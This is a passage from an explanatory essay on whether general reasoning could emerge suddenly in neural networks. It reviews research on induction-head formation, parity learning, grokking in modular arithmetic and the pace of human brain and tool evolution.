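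This theory also suggests that a core with great value for prediction should arrive early. A core that helped with most kinds of text would be a strong pattern, and strong patterns are learned first. It could still arrive late if the training data rewarded it only weakly, but then the loss should also drop slowly, as it did for the weakest pattern in the linear example. It could also arrive late if it consisted of many parts that multiply, which produces a long wait and then a quick drop. Ruthenis and others who expect a sudden arrival need this second explanation, or something like it.

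However, a large step in ability need not produce a large step in loss. Yudkowsky suggested this when he told Christiano that the core might at first do nothing remarkable on existing tests. A skill that matters for one token in 10,000 barely affects the total loss, even if a proof depends on that token. So the smooth loss curves of language models are evidence against a core that suddenly improves prediction everywhere, but much weaker evidence against one that rarely affects prediction and matters a great deal when it does.

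If general reasoning consists of many small skills, a network doesn't learn it at any single moment. Under the quantization model, the network would learn common skills early and rare ones late, and the total loss would not show which skill was coming next. Some skills would also depend on others. Carrying, for instance, is useless to a network that can't yet add two digits.

Experiments so far suggest that loss falls in many small steps, but they cover models with at most tens of millions of weights. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured their addition model every 20 training steps, and they warn that this may take too much compute for larger models.

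## Can training build one part of a circuit before the whole works?

Part of a circuit can lower the loss very slightly long before it is noticeably useful, so gradient descent could build it before the whole works. This may be how training could build the machinery of general reasoning even if, as Thane Ruthenis expects, that machinery brings no visible benefit until it is complete.

### How much signal each part receives

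Under gradient flow, each weight moves at a speed equal to minus the slope of the loss in that weight's direction. The loss changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all the weights, of slope times speed. Since the speed is minus the slope, every term in the sum is minus a square:

dL/dt = −(∂L/∂w₁)² − (∂L/∂w₂)² − ... = −|gradient|²

The loss therefore falls at every moment unless all the slopes are zero, in which case no weight moves. So requiring each stage to lower the loss rules out nothing that gradient flow could otherwise build. How quickly training builds each part depends on how steep the slope is for that part.

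Suppose a circuit's effect is the product of the strengths of its three parts, each with a full strength of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If all three parts are at 0.1, each grows at a rate of about 0.01. If two are already complete, the one at 0.1 grows at 0.9, which is 90 times faster. If one part is missing entirely and the others are at 0.1, the missing part grows at 0.01, and the others don't start growing until it has some strength. If two parts are missing, none of the parts grow. A part that is useless alone can therefore grow as long as all the other parts have at least a little strength.

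Real training differs from gradient flow in several ways, one of which is the size of its steps. In the toy network with the loss (w − 3)², a step size of 1.1 moves w from 0 to 6.6 and raises the loss from 9 to almost 13.

Random batches add noise, which can push weights away from a point where the average slope is zero. A saddle point is "strict" if the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a review, notes that noise lets gradient methods leave strict saddle points efficiently, though the time spent near a saddle can still dominate training. Two missing parts that multiply create a strict saddle, but with three or more the loss has no curvature at that point, so the result about noise doesn't apply.

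Many training methods also use momentum, which updates the weights using an average of recent gradients. Momentum can carry a weight across a flat stretch of the loss or up a small rise, but only if earlier gradients have set it moving.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, often hinders the growth of unfinished parts. In the three-part circuit, a decay rate above 0.1 would shrink parts that start at 0.1 faster than the gradient strengthens them. Barak and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks trained on a limited set of parity examples. More weight decay helped the networks generalize, but too much stopped them from learning.

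Networks start from random weights, so a weak version of each part usually exists by chance. Training may also have built some parts already for another purpose.

### The induction head

The best-studied multi-part circuit in language models is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. The copy head in the Pythia models' list-repeating task is an induction head. When "Ada" reappears in a text after "Ada Lovelace", the induction head can find "Lovelace" and copy it because a previous-token head has already marked that word as following "Ada". The procedure is short and works for any pair of words.

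Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing the model's weights, by comparing each model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had seen about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the total loss curve showed a small bump where the loss fell more steeply than before or after. In large models this window took up perhaps 1–2% of training.

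Even there, the loss didn't fall on every token. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Training can make some predictions worse when doing so lowers the average loss.

One-layer models showed no bump and never developed induction heads, because the circuit needs two layers. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that each head could match a position by a blend of that position's token and the one before it. The models therefore no longer had to learn the previous-token part. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. These results suggest that the lack of the previous-token part had been holding back the rest of the circuit.

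The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for each of these, and they acknowledge that models might learn to combine layers in general during the same window, which would produce other abilities too. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found similar timing in two other models with about a billion weights each. Induction appeared after about 6 billion tokens in one and 10 billion in the other, though the study compared only ten checkpoints. Induction persisted through the rest of training, but the heads that performed it changed.

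### Which part delays the whole

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why the induction circuit appears abruptly by training a small transformer with two attention layers. Each example showed two labeled pictures of handwritten characters, then a picture of one of those characters for the model to label. The labels changed randomly between examples, so the model couldn't memorize them. It first learned to pick one of the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. After a plateau, its accuracy jumped to 99.99%.

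Singh and colleagues then repeated the training while holding some of the circuit's computations at their finished values from the start, a method they call clamping, and letting the rest of the network learn as usual. For these runs they kept only one head in the second layer.

| What the researchers supplied | How the rest was learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
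| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| All the first layer's work | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer's work and copying | An almost smooth decline |
| The first layer's work and matching | A smooth decline |

One study concluded that three parts interact. One marks each token with the token before it, one matches the query to the right mark, and one copies the label to the output. The copying contributes to the delay as much as the other two parts do, although researchers had usually thought it was easy.

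Which part delays the circuit depends on the data. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of character, matching took longer to learn but copying didn't. Using more labels made copying much harder to learn without slowing matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit. Each part also formed much faster alone than the full circuit did, as one would expect if the delay comes mainly from each part's learning depending on the others.

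Clamping shows that a part is easy to learn when its partners are finished, as in the three-part example where growth was 90 times faster. In an ordinary run the partners are weak, and researchers have to look inside the network during the plateau to see how much each part grows.

### Inside the plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The first output only had to copy the first input, and the network learned this early, while its other answers stayed poor. Between about step 50 and step 150, the loss barely moved, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose steadily. That share went from near zero to about 80% by the end of training.

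They tested whether attention was the bottleneck by changing it during training. Multiplying attention to the correct positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they gave the network finished attention weights and trained only the later layers, the plateau disappeared. The plateau remained when they gave it finished versions of its other components instead. Baherwani and colleagues found the same on a harder task built from parities. Their model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but learned immediately when they biased its attention towards the right pattern.

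The reason attention lags is clearest in a model simple enough to solve. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero. It proved that training changes the model in only 19 independent ways, and found that three numbers are enough to form an induction head. One sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it, one how strongly the query matches the marked labels, and one how strongly the result affects the output. These three always emerge in the same order.

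The circuit's structure prevents its parts from all starting to learn together. While the output number is zero, nothing the attention layers do can affect the answer, so they receive no training signal. The output number, which is applied last in the circuit, can improve first because untrained attention averages evenly over the text, and that average contains a little of the correct label. The correct label's share is 1/21 with 10 labelled items plus the query, and 1/201 with 100 items. Once the output number has grown, matching also receives a faint signal, because the even average in the first layer includes a trace of the right item. The link from each label to its own item receives a signal only after matching has begun.

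Training also takes longer to act on faint signals. Muşat and colleagues proved that the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a different attention model with small starting weights and finds the same lag. The weights outside the attention mechanism organize quickly, while those that determine where the model attends stay near their starting size.

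The abrupt change could also come from the data, if the model happens to meet some especially instructive texts. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested this by estimating which training samples did most to form induction heads. The influential samples were spread evenly over training, even though the heads themselves appeared abruptly. Within the window from step 1,400 to 1,500, influential samples taken from earlier or later periods worked better than random ones, and induction continued to develop even when the researchers hid 95% of the samples. They describe this as steady accumulation. This makes a lucky batch an unlikely cause, but unlike Gopalani and Hu, the researchers didn't measure the growth of each part directly.

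### When no layer can learn alone

The induction head's early training signal comes from a rough mixture of information that contains some of the right answer. Parity's partial products provide no such signal, but Barak and colleagues found that a deep network could still learn parity if all its layers trained together.

The network's layers square their inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, squaring x₁ + x₂ gives 2 + 2x₁x₂, so one layer can compute the product of two signs. A second layer can combine x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in the same way to get the product of all four.

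Suppose we train the first layer to predict the answer by itself, then freeze it and train the next. The first layer can produce only constants, single signs and products of two signs, none of which correlates with the four-way product. Barak and colleagues showed that the first layer's average gradient is exactly zero, so layer-by-layer training can't do better than chance.

When all the layers train together, the gradient that reaches the first layer depends on what the second layer does with its output. If one neuron contains a trace of x₃x₄, which random starting weights can supply, strengthening x₁x₂ in another neuron slightly improves the final answer, and vice versa. A network with two neurons in its first layer and one in its second learned every parity of up to four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. In each case, all ten random starts succeeded within 20,000 steps. With one more layer,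 networks learned parities of up to six inputs within 50,000 steps, and some of seven or eight within 500,000.

The experiment used small networks and short parities, and the number of training steps rose quickly with the number of inputs. Still, it contradicts the idea that training must complete one useful component before starting the next.

### A search that needed stepping-stones

Biologists have asked a version of this question since Darwin, who worried about organs such as the eye, and linguists ask it about the language faculty. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied the biological version with computer programs that copy themselves, make random copying errors and compete for processing time. The ancestral program had 50 instructions and could only replicate.

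A program received extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Computing EQU takes at least five uses of the only logic instruction available, and a program received no extra time for it if even one bit was wrong.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
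|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations that could earn only the EQU reward tried about 21 million different programs each on average, compared with 12 million in the populations that could earn all nine rewards. None of the 50 evolved EQU, but that result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. The experiment therefore shows that EQU is much harder to reach without stepping-stones, though it may still be possible. EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions went unrewarded (middle row), so no particular stepping-stone was essential.

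EQU still appeared suddenly. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program that performed it differed from its parent by a single mutation, and in the other four by two. The parents already performed four to eight simpler functions. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the first EQU program needed 35 of its 60 instructions for the task, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. Someone who tested only for EQU would have seen no sign of it until the whole function appeared, although most of its machinery was already in use.

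Some harmful mutations helped EQU evolve. In that same population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed one of the simpler functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed this mutation, EQU disappeared. EQU depended on a harmful mutation of this kind in three of the 23 populations. Noise can play a similar role in training by moving weights in directions that briefly raise the loss.

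Evolution in this experiment had much less information to guide it than gradient descent does. A program with most of EQU's instructions in place received no more reward than one with none, unless those instructions did something else. Gradient descent can follow an improvement of one part in a million if it averages over enough data. The finding of zero out of 50 therefore applies most directly to training that rewards only complete success, such as reinforcement learning on long proofs where a checker evaluates only the result.

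### Parts that training built for something else

When a circuit has many parts, reusing parts learned for other tasks greatly reduces the number of examples needed to detect the training signal. Suppose the strengths of ten parts multiply, and each part is at a tenth of its full strength. The signal to any one part is the product of the other nine strengths, or one billionth. If the noise from a single example is about 1, detecting that signal requires averaging about 10¹⁸ examples. If training has already completed seven of the parts for other tasks, each of the remaining three gets a signal of 0.01, which takes about 10,000 examples to detect.

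Induction heads seem to benefit somewhat from reuse. In the transformer that Singh and colleagues trained, the first-layer heads directly lowered the loss early in training, before the induction circuit formed, and stopped doing so later. Singh and colleagues think the heads may have been using simple statistics about which tokens go together. This shows that a layer can help before the circuit exists, though it doesn't prove that the early work prepared the heads for their later role. Reuse can also continue after the circuit forms. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) mentions earlier work in which models reused induction heads across competing strategies during training.

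A part that was useful elsewhere can also get in the way. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) models two strategies that help and compete with each other as a network trains. The faster one, learning from the examples in the text, can fade once the slower one takes over. When the researchers changed the data to remove the slower strategy's long-run advantage, the faster one lasted.

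### What training can reach by degrees

Training can build a circuit in visible stages if each part improves some prediction, as in a staircase function, or if the parts first develop for other tasks. It can also build a circuit whose parts are useful only together, provided that each part is weakly present from the start and passes on a little of the right information. In both the induction head and the jointly trained parity networks, such parts grow gradually while the loss stays nearly flat, and then the loss drops.

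A circuit is hard to build one part at a time when many parts are missing, none of them is useful for anything else, and the feedback is so weak that noise swamps it. It is even harder when parts have no effect until they are exactly right, because training then has no gradient to follow.

This narrows what Ruthenis and others need to assume. A general core with two or three new parts could form much as an induction head does, with ability rising sharply while the circuit forms gradually inside the model. Training would probably have to build most of a ten-part core beforehand, as the leap law also suggests. Much of the core would then be in use before it was complete, and researchers could look for those parts in models that don't yet reason well.

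## Grokking: late generalization in networks that have memorized their data

While an induction head forms, the loss stays nearly flat at a fairly high level. In grokking, the training loss is already close to zero. The network answers every training question correctly but does no better than chance on new ones. It starts to get those right only much later. Thane Ruthenis expects general reasoning to develop this way.

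### Filling in a table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. The network saw half of the table's 9,312 entries and had to predict the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no direct information that 5 comes after 4.

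The network got almost all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps. It hardly improved on the unseen entries until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. In the meantime, its loss on the unseen entries rose, presumably because it became more confident in its wrong answers.

The delay was longer with less training data. Another table listed the results of combining reorderings of five objects. When the network trained on 25–30% of that table, removing 1% of the data raised the typical time to generalize by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and unseen entries rose more closely together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network didn't generalize within 100,000 steps even when it trained on 95% of the table.

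### Addition by waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, then worked out from its weights how it did the addition.

On a clock, adding means turning the hand. The network does something similar. It represents a number a by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs with identities that many people learn at school:

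cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Finally, for each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Adding the two waves widens the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer from about 0.0015 to 0.045. The network used five frequencies. The algorithm therefore has parts that are useful separately, because each extra wave can widen the gap, but the steps within a single wave help only in combination.

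Nanda and colleagues tested their account by deleting parts of the network's output. When they deleted nearly everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they deleted the five frequencies instead, the network did worse than random guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same method with different frequencies.

The method also works for multiplication. Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplication modulo a prime number can be done by adding exponents, because every number except zero is a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on multiplication turns the task into addition this way.

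These results somewhat support Nate Soares's picture of good reasoning as a bowl that training slides into from many starting points. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same sums.

### Three phases

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could define two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that track a circuit as it forms. For the restricted loss, they keep only the five key frequencies in the output. This loss falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. For the excluded loss, they remove those frequencies and test the network on its training data. This loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for answers it used to produce by memorization.

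The table gives the phases for their main run. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which here was a single training step.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Restricted loss stays high, excluded loss falls along with the training loss |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | Restricted loss starts to fall, excluded loss rises |
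| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling, excluded loss levels off |

The general circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary loss curves were flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been outweighing the circuit's output. In all five runs memorization ended at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the other two phases varied.

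So the network had been assembling the solution for a long time, as in the hidden progress on sparse parity. But the researchers found the key frequencies by examining the finished network. They also tried a version of the measure that checks all 56 possible frequencies. This version doesn't require the finished network, but it still requires knowing that the network adds with waves. Neither version let them predict when the jump would come.

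### Why the general solution replaces the memorized one

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay causes a network to keep changing after it answers every training question correctly. They call a circuit efficient if it produces a high score for the right answer with small weights. Once the training answers are right, the network can still lower its overall loss by shifting from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

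Suppose the right answer to a training question needs a total score of 10. The general circuit needs one unit of weight size per point, and the memorizing circuit needs two. Weight decay acts like a penalty of half the square of each circuit's weight size. The penalty is 200 for the memorizing circuit alone (half of 20²) and 50 for the general circuit alone. It is lowest, at 40, when the general circuit supplies 8 points and the memorizing circuit supplies 2. In networks whose layers multiply, using the general circuit alone can give the lowest penalty.

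Every mixture of the memorizing and general circuits that gives the right answer a total of 10 points on the training questions has the same training loss. On an unseen question, however, the memorizing circuit adds its points to a wrong answer. If the network is choosing between only that answer and the right one, it gives the right one a probability of 12% when the general circuit supplies 4 of the 10 points and 88% when it supplies 6. A steady shift from the memorizing circuit to the general one can therefore change the network's answers rapidly.

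The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the data grow, because it must store another answer for each new example. Each of the 113 possible answers takes about 6.8 bits to specify, so the answers to the 3,831 training sums in Nanda and colleagues' main run take about 26,000 bits, or 3.3 kilobytes. The general rule stays the same length however many sums the network is trained on. This is the clearest case in which compactness helps one algorithm replace another. With enough data and some weight decay, a network moves towards the short rule even after it has memorized every training answer.

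Varma and colleagues inferred that the two circuits are equally efficient at some critical amount of data. To compare the circuits, they trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from waves. Only the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same score when they had more data.

The theory also predicted an effect that Varma and colleagues called "ungrokking" and believed nobody had reported. They trained a network on the whole table until it was perfect, then continued training it on only a small part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to this threshold.

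They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, or 12–16% of the table, to look for cases where the two circuits were closely matched. At least six networks ended with middling accuracy on unseen sums, 83% in one example. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels before reaching perfect accuracy. The improvement sometimes came in stages, even though the rule is exact.

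A delay also requires the general circuit to be both more efficient than the memorizing circuit and slower to learn. In a simple simulation, Varma and colleagues gave a network one circuit of each kind, with adjustable strengths. If the general circuit was less efficient, accuracy on new data never improved. If the network could learn both at the same speed, it generalized immediately. They leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn, but the wave circuit, like the induction head, has several parts that depend on each other.

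Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the division network that took nearly a million steps to generalize was trained without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly, and that the two effects add up.

A short rule also needn't be efficient in this sense. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained on sparse parity ended up with larger weights than they had when they first fitted the training data. None of the 15 runs showed delayed generalization.

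### Learning the same rule without the delay

Changing the amount of data is the simplest way to remove the delay. Nanda and colleagues got these results:

| Task and training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Sums modulo 113, 10–20% of the table | No generalization within 40,000 epochs |
| Sums modulo 113, 30–50% | Generalization after a delay |
| Sums modulo 113, 60% or more | Generalization immediately |
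| Sums modulo 401, 30% | Generalization immediately, at every weight decay tried |
| Five-digit addition, 700 fixed sums | Generalization after a delay |
| Five-digit addition, new random sums at every step | Training and test loss fall together |

The networks that saw 60% or more of the table still learned to add with waves, so the same compact algorithm can be learned after a long delay or without one. For a table modulo 401, 30% of the table is about 48,000 sums, and memorizing that many is inefficient from the start. A table modulo 53 is small enough to memorize efficiently, and the network trained on it generalized only when the researchers raised the weight decay fivefold.

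*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) similarly finds that the range of model sizes that reliably show a delay narrows as the modulus grows. At moduli 193, 197 and 199, none of the tested sizes showed a delay in all ten runs.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking by the size of the weights. They argue that networks generalize well within a zone of moderate weight sizes. A network that starts with weights far above this zone fits its training data quickly but generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk them. If the weights start at twice the right size, this takes about 690 steps when they shrink by 0.1% per step, and about 6,900 when they shrink by 0.01%.

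Liu and colleagues tested this by training a network on sums modulo 113, starting with slightly smaller weights than usual and rescaling them during training to keep their overall size constant. The network's accuracy on seen and unseen sums then rose at almost the same time.

They also created a delay where none normally occurs, by training a network to classify movie reviews with only 1,000 reviews and starting weights six times the normal size. It fitted the training reviews within 100 steps but did not start to generalize until about step 1,000, and the improvement was more gradual than on arithmetic. With normal starting weights the delay disappeared. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reports a longer delay in a single run, in which a network with starting weights five times the standard size fitted its training sums modulo 17 by step 400 but did not pass 90% accuracy on unseen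 sums until around step 10,500.

Learning can be sudden even without a long period in which the network is perfect on its training data but performs poorly on other data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks plenty of data, the training and test losses still dropped sharply together some way into training. A network that learned to continue repeated sequences, with new sequences at every step, also improved abruptly as induction heads formed.

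### What sets the length of the delay

Truong and colleagues measured the delay between memorization and generalization across 293 training runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity. They found that the delay is inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate, and grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared weights of the memorized solution and those of the general one. With their usual settings, weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step. The ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5, which gives a delay of roughly 2,000 to 3,400 steps, up to a constant factor. Almost quadrupling the ratio therefore makes the delay only about 1.7 times as long.

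Other measurements also show that the grokking delay is almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay, so doubling the weight decay roughly halves the delay, within the range where the network can still learn. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives this relationship and tests it in 102 runs. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which ran 12 networks at each setting, found that the delay varies with weight decay raised to the power −1.02.

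These regularities make grokking less mysterious but reveal little about how a circuit forms. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found late generalization in linear regression, which only fits a weighted sum of fixed inputs and has no internal circuit. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models whose features never change show the same relationship between delay and weight decay. A long delay is therefore weak evidence that a network is assembling an algorithm internally. To find out, researchers have to examine its internals, as Nanda and colleagues did.

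### Features that improve under a flat loss

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, set out to show that a network can keep improving internally while its training loss barely changes. They trained 20 one-hidden-layer networks on sums modulo 31, each with different starting weights and training data. Before starting the runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000.

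During that window, every network kept all its training answers correct and its training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to over 90% in all 20 runs. The share of the hidden layer's activity that depended only on the sum a + b, the quantity that determines the correct answer, rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The ideal solution for a closely related design scores only 0.4, so this share is larger than it may look.

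Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features at each stage, using only the training sums. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. The features could already support the right answers, but the network's own output layer wasn't yet using them well. Someone could run this check without knowing anything about waves, though it requires sums the network hasn't seen.

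The training method was unusual, which limits how far the result applies. Apart from weight decay, each update moved the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient was, so a flat loss didn't slow the weights down. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved that a network can improve while its loss stays flat, but only for networks that start from specially constructed weights. For random starting weights, the evidence is experimental. In a one-block transformer trained similarly, the training loss even rose while accuracy on unseen sums approached 100%.

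### Large language models

Most language-model training lacks the conditions that produce grokking. A model is trained on an enormous amount of text and is shown much of it only a few times, which is closer to Nanda and colleagues' stream of new random sums than to their fixed set of 700. As of 2022, Liu and colleagues had seen no clear sign of grokking in large language models, and they suggested that the structure of language may be too messy for one clean solution.

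*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looked for grokking by tracking which training samples a model had memorized at each stage and how well it scored on standard tests in the same subject. It found "local grokking" within particular groups of data, where test scores jumped after the loss on a group had levelled off. It found no model-wide grokking, in which the model would memorize most of its data at about the same time and later improve on most tests together. The model instead memorized different samples at different times.

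This suggests many small delayed gains, and even those are hard to interpret. The tests were standard benchmarks, not unseen parts of the same data. The model also kept training on other text, so a late improvement might come from the samples it had already memorized or from text it trained on later.

Some researchers use "grokking" more loosely. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) mentions work that describes how models learn to copy through induction heads as grokking-like. But induction heads lower the training loss as they form, so the model doesn't have to fit its data first and generalize later.

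Further training doesn't guarantee grokking. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a transformer with 10.6 million weights on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps. It reached about 98% on problems like those it had trained on but stayed at 0% on held-out problems. The model may have needed more data, more weight decay or more time.

### How much carries over to a general core

Grokking supports part of what Ruthenis expects, since a compact circuit can grow for a long time without any visible benefit, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to see it growing. Grokking also supports the idea that training can favour a general method over memorized answers because the general method is compact.

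But the general circuit is invisible in these experiments because the network has already memorized a closed table. The training loss is so low that the circuit can barely reduce it, and the memorized answers swamp the circuit's output on new questions. A general core in a language model would have to improve predictions on text that the model hasn't memorized. If a partly built core did that, the loss would fall at least slightly as the core grew. The modular-arithmetic results also suggest that more data would shorten the delay, because memorizing becomes less efficient as the data grows, while the rule's efficiency stays the same.

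The tasks also have one exact rule. Liu and colleagues point out that in arithmetic, the quality of a network's internal representation determines whether it gets everything right or does no better than guessing, whereas for handwritten digits it determines whether accuracy is 95% or 100%. Varma and colleagues say their explanation depends on there being no circuits between the memorizing ones and the general ones. They expect realistic training to involve many kinds of circuit, with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Reasoning about the world seems closer to realistic training in this respect, since a rough forecast or a mostly sound plan is often useful. If general reasoning has useful approximations, a network could learn them one after another instead of jumping from memorized answers to the complete method.

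A model that trains repeatedly on a fixed set of problems would be a better candidate for grokking than one that reads new text. Suppose developers reward a model for solving the same 5,000 proofs until it solves all of them. It could learn each proof separately or learn how to prove things, and its success rate on those proofs would not show which it had done. Testing it regularly on new proofs would show when its general ability appeared. To see that ability growing before it appears in those tests, the developers would need something like Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's substitute output layer.

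## How fast human reasoning evolved

Experiments in which small networks learn short rules have not produced general reasoning. Evolution has produced it at least once, and people who expect general reasoning to arrive suddenly treat that case as their best evidence. Human brains have much the same parts as other apes' brains, yet only humans built science and industry. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but not 10% of our impact on the environment, and he infers that a small addition to an ape brain can produce a huge range of new abilities. Soares points out that machines took humans far past every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, so the curves for the whole animal kingdom bend sharply at our species.

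Those curves don't measure reasoning, however. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without aircraft. The analogy treats as one three quantities that could change at different speeds: anatomy (the size and shape of the brain), individual reasoning (what one person can work out alone), and accumulated culture (the tools and knowledge that a population passes on). A compact general core would be part of individual reasoning, which leaves no fossils.

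### Bones and stone tools

Three million years ago, our ancestors' brains had a volume of about 450 cubic centimetres, slightly more than a chimpanzee's. The average today is about 1,350. This threefold increase took roughly 120,000 generations, so brains grew by less than a thousandth of a percent per generation on average. Püschel and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, fitted statistical models of the human family tree to fossils covering seven million years. They found that brains mostly grew gradually within each species, rather than jumping in size whenever a new species appeared.

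*The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) used CT scans to reconstruct the space inside 20 fossil skulls of *Homo sapiens*. The oldest, from about 300,000 years ago, already held brains as large as ours, but brain shape became rounder gradually and reached the modern range later, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The reconstructions show only the brain's outer surface, so a change in its wiring might not appear in them.

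Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the distinct steps needed to make the tools found at 57 sites and compared them with the steps in other primates' tools and in stone flaking by beginners. Until about 1.8 million years ago, the ancient tools were no more complex than these. The number of steps then rose to between four and seven, and after about 600,000 years ago it ranged from five to 18. They take the last rise as a sign that people had begun to build on techniques they inherited. By then, brains had been growing for more than two million years.

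Archaeologists once thought that a much later and sharper change had followed. Art, ornaments and finely made tools become common in Europe from about 45,000 years ago, and Richard Klein argued that a genetic change to the brain some 50,000 years ago was the cause. McBrearty and Brooks (2000) disputed this account in *The revolution that wasn't*, a review of sites across Africa where blades, bone tools, pigments and long-distance exchange appear tens of thousands of years earlier, at different places and times. The dispute depends heavily on dating, and radiocarbon works back only to about 50,000 years, so archaeologists date older sites in other ways, such as estimating when grains of sand were last exposed to sunlight.

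In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) also reject the idea that complex behaviours appeared suddenly as a package, but they doubt that these behaviours built up steadily across Africa. Innovations appeared in one region, lasted for a while and vanished, and there were long periods of little change. Scerri and Will attribute this mostly to population size and how well populations were connected, and see no direct link to a change in the brain. Neubauer and colleagues had suggested such a link because the rounder brain and more complex behaviour appeared over roughly the same period.

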